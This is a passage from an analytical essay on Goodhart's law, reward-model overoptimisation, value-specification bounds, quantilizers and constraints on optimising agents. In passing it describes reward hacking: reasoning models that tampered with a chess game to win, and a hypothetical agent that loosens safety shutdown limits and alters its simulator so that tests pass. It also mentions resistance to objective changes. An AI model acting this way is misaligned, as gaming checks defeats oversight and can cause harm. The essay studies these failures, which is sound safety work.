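| Arrivals in 2016, new models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Arrivals in 2016, new models, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

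Across their ten analyses, Bansak and colleagues obtain model-free estimates ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. They conclude that the original results show no evidence of a winner's curse.

All ten estimates are positive, which suggests that matching helps, although the analyses share much of their data and four of the model-free intervals include zero. The estimates are much less informative about whether the model overestimated the gain. In the first row, a true gain of 7 points is well within both intervals, and the model's estimate would be nearly twice that.

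Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation protected their models by pulling predictions towards the average, which understated the differences between locations. In the two-city example, regularisation instead created a difference that did not exist. The effect depends on how the model treats rarely used locations, so knowing that a model is regularised is not enough to determine the direction of its error.

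### Goodhart's law

A fitted model is one example of a proxy, a measurable or codified stand-in that an agent maximises instead of true value. Exam results and citation counts are others. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

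In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise their classification. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency*.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal | A team that picks basketball players by height alone misses better, shorter ones |
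| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | A moderate dose cures more patients than a small one, but a huge dose poisons them |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Cooling a thermometer lowers the reading but not the fever |
| Adversarial | Other people manipulate the proxy | Applicants copy keywords from a job advertisement into their CVs |

The optimizer's curse is a regressional failure, which *Embedded Agency* describes as the easiest form to deal with because Bayesian shrinkage corrects it. Extremal failures, such as the treatment that worked up to a level of 0.99, are harder to anticipate because they involve extrapolation.

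### When more search helps, stops helping or does harm

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how true value changes as an agent selects ever more strictly by a proxy. The paper models the proxy M as the true value V plus an error, which is independent of V in most of the cases it covers. The effect on true value depends largely on the error's tail, meaning how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size grows.

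A simpler example shows why. Half of the options are worth 10 and half are worth 0. Three models make different kinds of error, but each model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5, and its estimates correlate with true value at 0.71. The table shows the average true value of the options whose estimates exceed a given threshold.

| Estimates above | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
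|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

(The exponential errors can be positive or negative. The power-law errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the chance of a large error falls roughly with the cube of its size.)

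For an estimate to exceed 50, a good option needs an error above 40 and a worthless one needs an error above 50. Normal errors have a light tail, which makes errors above 50 about 80 million times rarer than errors above 40, so almost every option with an estimate above 50 is good. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, which makes errors above 50 about half as common as errors above 40, so roughly a third of the options with estimates above 50 are worthless. With exponential errors, each additional 10 points makes an error about 17 times rarer, so raising the threshold beyond 10 doesn't change the share of options above it that are worthless.

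Search strength is how thoroughly an agent searches for an option with a high estimate, for example how many options she compares. With power-law errors, an agent who picks at random from the roughly one quarter of options with estimates above 10 can expect a value of 9.6. If she compares 10,000 options and takes the one with the highest estimate, she can expect only about 6.3. She could not predict this drop from average accuracy, which is the same for all three models.

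El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, further search eventually becomes useless, which they call weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, further search eventually lowers the true value of the chosen option towards what the agent would get without searching, which they call strong Goodhart. But if true values also follow a power law, with a heavier tail than the errors, more search keeps helping, because an extremely high estimate probably belongs to an extremely good option.

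They derive a rough warning from this. If estimates correlate with true value at ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is almost half of the options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. The warning assumes that errors are heavy-tailed and fairly small. At 0.71, the correlation in the table, it would rule out any selection, but discarding about three quarters of the options is still worthwhile with power-law errors.

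Their simulation of a recommendation system shows how large the damage can be. In the simulation, a user's taste drifts towards what the system has already shown, and the value model underestimates this drift. The model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores across 100,000 randomly drawn settings for the system. The best of these settings has a true score of 56,539, but the one the model rates highest has a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, because the simulated user consists of only a few equations.

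### When errors depend on true value

Errors often depend on true value. A salesman with a poor product, for example, may put more effort into making it look good. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore drops the assumption of independence.

If true values and errors are jointly normal and average zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value of an option estimated at M is

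(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × M

Suppose the variance of true value is 100 and the variance of the estimate's error is 64. If their covariance is 0, each additional point of estimate adds 0.61 points of expected true value. If it is 40, so that better options also tend to get larger errors, each point adds 0.57. More search helps in both cases, but Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation between estimate and true value among the selected options falls towards zero. They call this benign Goodhart, where the estimate gets worse at ranking the best options but true value continues to rise.

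In the normal case, search does harm only if a + c is negative. The estimates are then negatively correlated with true value from the start, and we could detect this by testing them on ordinary options.

A heavy tail removes that safeguard. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, true values are never below zero and the largest errors tend to belong to the worst options. As the agent selects more strictly, the expected true value falls to zero, the minimum. It falls faster when the error tail is somewhat lighter, contrary to what the independent case might suggest. The agent therefore needs to know which options have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

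### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train language models using human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. If they optimise too hard, the answers get higher scores while people like them less.

Measuring this with human judges would require a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They treated the scores from this "gold model" as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

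They searched against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. The researchers measured search strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

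If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score was close to

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score is then 0.90 with 10 answers, 1.18 with 100 and 1.25 with 1,000, close to the peak. With 60,000 answers it falls to 1.16, although the winning answer's proxy score is higher than ever. Near the peak the curve is quite flat, so a moderate excess of search does little damage.

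Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted new results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law applies.

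The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human preferences. The experiment measures how far the scores of two reward models diverge under search, not how satisfied people would be with the answers. People's satisfaction might start to fall earlier or later than the gold model's score does.

### How much search the data can support

More recent work relates the benefit of search to the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs. If K is the divergence allowed and N the number of comparisons, the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

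√(min(log N, K))

This formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results, and it held for different proxy sizes, noisy labels and both optimisation methods they tried.

Part of the proof is that, in their model, the data give no information about an answer that appears in no comparison, so its expected value is the average, even if the proxy scores it highly. N comparisons can cover at most 2N answers. If true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 2N answers exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2N) in expectation. The agent can't expect to gain more than this, however many answers she searches.

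The limit set by log N therefore rises slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log N. An agent who searches less than this leaves some of the information in the data unused, and one who searches more risks over-optimising.

Their formula levels off instead of falling because it describes what a well-designed procedure can gain from the data. It does not guarantee that a particular proxy will stay at that level under further search. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and others that found a rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. So the pattern also occurs beyond the models and method that Gao and colleagues used, although the 2026 measurements still use a gold model in place of people.

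The researchers in these experiments can find the point where more search stops helping only because they can look up every answer's gold score, and an agent who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't find this point in advance, because nobody can specify the goal precisely enough to determine the tail of the error. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default, because human preferences are complex and the proxy leaves many things unconstrained. They conclude that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. As an example of a proxy failing under pressure, they describe reasoning models that were told to beat a chess program and often tampered with the game when they seemed unable to win by legal moves.

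Not knowing how heavy an error's tail is gives good reason to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. The theorems Maier and colleagues rely on cover particular families of distributions, and in some of those families more search keeps helping. A light tail wouldn't guarantee safety either. In the treatment example, no error exceeds 100 points, and the maximiser still loses everything she could have gained.

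## How much a value function must contain, and what weaker search achieves

Designers can protect against a proxy that fails under thorough search by putting more information about what they value into the proxy, or by having the agent search less thoroughly. A 2026 theorem gives a minimum for the information the first approach needs.

### Objectives that score outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, however the agent brings them about, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions, as when developers train an AI system to imitate people. (Both terms are narrower here than in ethics.) Scoring outcomes lets designers reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves, but the agent may find a method they would never have allowed.

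In their model, the designer's true value function gives each outcome a worth between −1 and 1, but it is too complex to write down, so the agent gets a proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Its probabilities are therefore correct, and all its mistakes come from errors in the worth the proxy gives to outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's values. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true value of any such policy, and roughly represents the designer's position before she deploys anything.

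The second baseline is a highly capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to the true one, such as the score an untrained network assigns to camera images. This agent might rearrange the world to get a high score, with terrible results for everyone else. The *primordial value* is the highest expected true value that maximising any such objective can achieve. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with cases where it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the primordial and contemporary values.

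Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it will struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent, rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests, might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. That could lead to a huge blackout. The designer could fix this failure once she knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

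The gap between the baselines is an assumption of the model, so the mathematics does not prove that maximising an arbitrary objective is worse than doing nothing. The safety threshold can also be set just below the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" might be only slightly worse than the status quo.

### The minimum number of bits

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands its environment could achieve that outcome. Expected attainability is the average of this probability over the environments the agent might face. If the agent could achieve an outcome with certainty in one environment out of four, and never in the others, the outcome's expected attainability is ¼.

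Let a be the highest expected attainability of any outcome and T the safety threshold. Let B be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value that such an agent gets. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true value is at least T, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true value function:

(1/a) × d(T, B), where d(T, B) = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

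The theorem assumes that each outcome's worth is drawn independently from the same distribution and is unrelated to what the agent can bring about.

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose 1 outcome in 100 is safe. Each outcome is randomly assigned to one of four possible environments and is attainable only there. The designer must write the proxy before she knows which environment the agent will face. The agent then produces the outcome with the highest proxy score among those attainable in its environment.

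The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in each of the four groups, or at least in enough of them. To guarantee a safe outcome in one group, the designer must supply log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, enough to pick out one possibility in 100. To be right half the time, she needs at least d(0.5, 0.01) = 2.33 bits. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help her identify them in the others, so being right half the time in all four takes at least 4 × 2.33 = 9.3 bits. She can't save bits by describing some groups well and others badly, because d rises increasingly fast as the required success rate increases.

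With a million environments instead of four, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. The table shows how the minimum changes under other assumptions, with the threshold still at 0.5.

| Highest attainability | B | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
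| 1 in a million | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 210 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 290 gigabytes |

A human comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so specifying a 290-kilobyte file this way would still take at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is nearly eight times as many as in the largest data set in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues. But designers can also use written instructions and existing text, which contain far more information.

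Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they are thinking of much larger numbers. They suggest that describing one outcome of the energy software, including every future log and request, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own interpretation, d depends on the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If 1 outcome in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough, no matter how long the full description is. Identifying a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if about 1 outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

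### When outcomes resemble one another

Very low attainability is easier to justify. Suppose every outcome includes the results of 100 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no outcome has an expected attainability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and the minimum rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ bits. That minimum is clearly wrong if nobody cares how the coins land. Theorem 1 gives it because it treats each pattern of tosses as a separate outcome whose value the designer must specify from scratch.

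Theorem 2 allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same worth, so that learning the worth of one member reveals the worth of the rest. The formula is unchanged, except that a now refers to the most attainable group. If the coin tosses are the only obstacle, a group that covers every pattern of tosses has an attainability of 1, and the minimum falls to 2.33 bits.

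Marklund and colleagues reply that generalising in this way is unlikely to solve the problem, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. If an agent in a predictable environment can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, the group is no more attainable than a single member. This assumption fails in the coin example, where the members of a group are attainable in different environments. A group of 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in a different one-in-a-million environment, has an attainability of 1 in 1,000. The minimum then falls from 2.3 million bits to 2,300, whereas it would stay at 2.3 million if all 1,000 were attainable in the same environment.

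Real cases probably lie in between. Marklund and colleagues describe their version of generalisation as extreme and leave a fuller treatment to later work, so the theorems don't establish how many bits a practical objective would need.

The other assumption, that an outcome's value is unrelated to how attainable it is, is also doubtful. A capable agent could nearly always switch itself off and leave things as they are, and designers usually know that this outcome is tolerable. An objective that ranked it first might take few bits to specify and be quite safe, but it would be useless. But if the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with the scoring, the attainable outcomes with high scores may be worse than average.

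The theorems also apply only to an agent that fully understands its environment and maximises a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly maximise anything, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, without treating outcomes as unrelated. They describe each state of the world by several attributes, all of which people want more of. The agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

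Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

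Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, and diversity and well-being each start at 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement each reach 7.1 and the other two reach 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, although the proxy has risen from 4 to 14.1.

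Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. This holds, for example, under suitable forms of diminishing returns, where each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, an agent that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete objective of this kind will eventually push true value below any given level.

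Fixing this need not take many bits. In the example, the designers only had to add two terms to the objective. The difficulty is that they might not think of an attribute, or might not know how to measure it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose remedies. One is for the agent to hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can, so that any gain in a correctly specified proxy is a real gain. In the example, this prevents the decline to 14.1 but also the rise to 20, because revenue and engagement are already as high as they can be without reducing the other attributes.

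Designers can achieve more by updating the objective. Suppose they first tell the agent to maximise revenue plus well-being while leaving engagement and diversity alone. The agent raises revenue and well-being to 5 each. They then tell it to maximise engagement plus diversity, and it raises those to 5 as well, for the best possible total of 20. This works only if the agent can leave an attribute alone when told to and doesn't resist changes to its objective. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that designers keep giving the agent feedback as it acts, instead of fixing the objective at the start.

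Small errors can be as harmful as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or go on to the terminal goal. Suppose reaching the terminal goal earns 100 points, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so pursuing it yields about 0.1 points a step. If the proxy mistakenly assigns 5 points a step to the instrumental goal, a maximiser stays there permanently and never achieves anything of value.

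### Searching less

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem concerns an agent that keeps all its options but searches them less thoroughly. It starts from a base policy, a set of probabilities for its options that it would follow without any search. It then chooses new probabilities to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the base policy)

where λ is the search strength. At λ = 0 the agent follows the base policy, and as λ grows it behaves more and more like a maximiser. The solution is to multiply each option's base probability by e to the power of λ times its score, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

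The example below has three kinds of option. An ordinary option is worth 0, and the base policy picks one 90% of the time. A good option is worth 10, and the base policy picks one just under 10% of the time. The model estimates both values correctly. A harmful option is worth −100, but the model estimates it at 30, and the base policy picks one only once in 100,000 choices.

| Search strength λ | Chance of a harmful option | Average true value |
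|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 20% | −13.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | −64.4 |

A moderate search is almost five times as good as none, but doubling its strength from 0.25 to 0.5 leads to disaster.

Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove in Theorem 3 that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some search strength will beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the equally promising base policies sometimes turn out better than others. Their proof uses a proxy made of a faint signal of true value plus independent noise. As λ rises from 0, true value at first increases in proportion to how much the base policies vary in true value.

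The theorem guarantees very little in practice. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer's own proxy is suitable, and the improvement could be tiny. It also does not give the right λ. In the example, the designer would need to know what the harmful option was worth to find the peak at about 0.25.

### Quantilizers

In the table, the chance of harm depends on how much the model overvalues the harmful option. If the estimate were 300 instead of 30, even a λ of 0.1 would make the agent choose it almost every time. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a procedure without this weakness. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy. The base policy might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one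 is.

With q at 0.1, the quantilizer in the example picks a good option 99.99% of the time and a harmful one 0.01% of the time. Its average true value is 9.99, twice the best result in the table. The example suits the quantilizer because the base policy picks a good option a tenth of the time.

A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the base policy's distribution and scales it up, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. Suppose the base policy is a person doing a job, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a hidden disaster that costs 1,000,000 points. The person's expected hidden cost is 1 point. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000, which it reaches if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. Its expected hidden cost is then 100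 points, so it is sure to be worth using only if it improves the rest of the result by more than 99 points.

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among procedures with this kind of guarantee. The guarantee holds regardless of which actions have hidden costs or how large any single cost is.

The same argument applies to best-of-n sampling from the base policy. The agent can choose an option only if one of the n draws produced it, so no option becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

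### What a safe base policy costs

The guarantee is useful only if the base policy rarely causes hidden harm. Suppose the base policy copies hospital staff who get 1% of drug doses wrong. If the value model doesn't penalise wrong doses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could get every dose wrong without violating the bound. If the model does penalise them, those actions will rank low and the agent will avoid most of them. *when to use quantilization* argues that the people who write an objective may forget some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The method depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for familiar errors but not for ones people make without noticing.

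Repeated choices weaken the protection. If the chance of disaster rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 per choice, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent choices rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. The protection is even weaker if harm requires a particular sequence of actions. A separate quantilizer at each of five steps could make a harmful sequence up to 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely. Applying a single quantilizer to whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the designer needs a base policy for whole plans. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

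The limit of 1/q applies to good actions too. If a researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10-million chance, even if the value model identifies the cure perfectly. A designer who wants methods that people would almost never think of must use a very small q, which makes the guarantee very weak.

### Satisficing and pessimism

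A satisficer accepts any option whose estimated value reaches a set threshold. In the example with three kinds of option, a satisficer that requires at least 5 and picks at random from the acceptable part of the base policy behaves like a quantilizer with q at 0.1. If it requires at least 20, only the harmful options qualify, so it gets −100. A quantilizer avoids this particular mistake because q fixes the share of the base policy it accepts, whereas the share that meets a satisficer's threshold could be tiny and consist entirely of overvalued options.

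MIRI also objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser is an effective way of reaching almost any threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if the base policy would do so very rarely.

A pessimistic agent, such as the one Buckman and colleagues studied, instead picks the option with the highest lower bound on its value. One simple version subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate. In the earlier example, option A was estimated at 12 with a standard error of 5, and option B at 20 with a standard error of 20. Subtracting one standard error leaves 7 for A and 0 for B, so the agent picks A, as it would with shrinkage.

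Pessimism and shrinkage can favour different options, because a lower bound penalises uncertainty even after the agent has corrected for it. Suppose that after shrinkage, option C has an expected value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and option D has an expected value of 14 with a standard deviation of 8. A pessimist who subtracts one standard deviation scores C at 8 and D at 6, so she picks C and gives up 4 points on average. That may be sensible if she suspects she has underestimated the errors.

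Pessimism doesn't help if the agent is confidently wrong. In the example of the treatment that works up to a level of 0.99 and fails at 1, the analyst had unlimited data, so the standard error of the fitted line was zero and the lower bound at the highest level equalled the estimate, 99.5. A pessimist using that bound would also choose the worthless treatment. A valid bound would have to allow for the possibility that the true relationship is not a straight line.

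### When a penalty for departing from the base policy fails

Developers who train language models on human preferences often subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. This is the earlier formula with β equal to 1/λ. They hope the penalty will keep the model close to answers that the reward model can score accurately.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the estimates have a heavy tail. By choosing an extremely overvalued option on rare occasions and otherwise following the base policy, an agent can then raise its average estimate as much as it likes while staying as close as it likes to that policy.

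Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of an estimate above t is 1/t³. The agent raises this chance to 10/t, which increases its average estimate by about 15 points whatever the value of t. The table shows the resulting divergence from the base policy. The last column shows the divergence for an exponential tail, where the base chance is e⁻ᵗ and the average estimate rises by about 10 points.

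| t | New chance of an estimate above t | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a power-law tail, the agent incurs almost no penalty for picking rarer and more extreme options. If the heavy tail comes only from errors and true values have a light tail, the agent's average true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they mean only that the search achieves nothing, whereas Marklund and colleagues use "catastrophe" for an outcome worse than the starting point.

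The penalty works if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true values are also light-tailed but have no upper limit, reducing the penalty raises expected true value without limit.

They don't claim that heavy-tailed errors always defeat a penalty in practice, because the harmful policies are one family among many that score well, and training may not lead to them. But they think failure is likely if developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Once the average estimate is large, an agent at the cap can gain more by finding more extreme errors than by giving good answers.

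To find out which case applies, they examined two reward models. One scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were approximately normal, which suggests a light tail. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have moved the language model 13.35 units of divergence from its starting point and raised its average score by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so they couldn't rule out texts with more extreme scores.

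A light tail doesn't fully explain what happens in practice either. Gao and colleagues found that too much search lowered the gold model's score, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only options worth between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The options with the highest estimates are then nearly all mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value of the selected option tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. By my calculation it tends to 1, because an option worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a high estimate. Either way, the agent stops benefiting from more search, even though the tail is light and the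 errors average zero for every true value.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward removes the problem of heavy tails. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) bounds the reward by replacing each answer's score with its percentile among the base model's answers. An answer that the reward model greatly overvalues then counts for no more than any other answer near the top. With penalty weights β of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, training on the base model's own answers raises the probability of only the top 23%, 5% and 1% of them, respectively.

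The result is close to a quantilizer. By the formula for the optimal policy, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before, so a β of 0.01 limits the increase to a factor of about 100. These figures come from the formula, so they don't show whether people would find the answers better.

Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where very large gains and losses can really occur and matter a great deal. If the agent's reward stops falling once losses reach 1 million dollars, it has no reason to prefer losing 1 million to losing 100 million.

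## How removing options changes the expected result

Searching less thoroughly makes an agent less likely to pick an overvalued option, while a constraint prevents her from picking one. An agent who may not break promises has to keep them even when breaking one really would do more good. But the constraint also stops her from breaking one when she wrongly thinks it would.

### Heiner's reliability condition

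In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, the economist Heiner (1983) worked out when this trade is worth making. He wanted to explain why people behave so regularly. An agent who found the best response to every small change in her circumstances would be very hard to predict. Heiner argued that people are predictable because they can't reliably find the best response, and so do better with a limited set of actions.

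Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the derivation. Take a single action, such as breaking a promise, and let

- p be the share of cases in which the action is right
- r be the chance that the agent takes it when it is right
- w be the chance that she takes it when it is wrong
- g be the gain from taking it when it is right
- l be the loss from taking it when it is wrong

If a constraint rules the action out, she does something else, which counts as 0. If she may take it, her average gain per case is

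prg − (1 − p)wl

This is positive, so that permission is better than a constraint, only if

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p

The left side measures how well she tells right occasions from wrong ones. Heiner called the right side the tolerance limit, the lowest reliability at which permitting the action does more good than harm.

Suppose breaking a promise is right in 5% of cases, the agent recognises 80% of those cases, and the gain and the loss are both 10. The limit is then 0.95/0.05 = 19. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases if she breaks 10% or 2% of the promises she should keep.

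| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| r/w | 8 | 40 |
| True exceptions taken, out of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| False exceptions taken, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Total gain from permission | −550 | 210 |
| Gain per case | −0.55 | 0.21 |

The agent with w = 0.1 keeps 90% of the promises she should keep, but there are so many of these that 70% of the promises she breaks are ones she should have kept. Under a constraint, she loses 400 points from true exceptions and avoids losing 950 from false ones. Under the same constraint, the agent with w = 0.02 also loses 400 points but avoids losing only 190.

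Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, proves the condition, building on Heiner's later papers. Here g and l compare the action with what the agent would do if that action were unavailable, so a constraint is worse if it leaves her with poor alternatives. If the alternatives were bad enough to raise g to 40, even the agent with w = 0.1 would gain 0.65 per case from being allowed to take the action. The proof assumes that removing one action doesn't change how well she chooses among the others. This assumption fails if she finds an equally harmful loophole.

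### Rare exceptions

The tolerance limit rises without bound as exceptions become rarer. In this table, the gain and loss are equal, and the agent still recognises 80% of true exceptions.

| Share of cases that are true exceptions | Tolerance limit | Highest acceptable w |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.08% |

This is why Heiner thought a good repertoire leaves out some actions that would help in unusual conditions. An exception is therefore a weak argument against a constraint unless the critic also shows that the agent would recognise the exception.

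Rare exceptions also make it harder to establish that the agent is reliable enough. If exceptions make up 5% of cases, she would need about 70 ordinary cases in a row without a false exception to be reasonably sure that w is below 4.2%. If w were any higher, she would have less than a 5% chance of a record that clean. If exceptions make up 0.1% of cases, w has to be much lower, and she would need about 3,700 ordinary cases in a row.

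A large gain can make up for the rarity of true exceptions. If 0.1% of cases are true exceptions, each true exception gains 10,000 and each false one loses 10, the limit is about 1, and almost any judgement better than chance is good enough. This supports an exception like Hooker's for preventing disasters. But the agent has to estimate the gain, and if she overestimates it, she could make exceptions that are not worth making.

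### A higher bar instead of a ban

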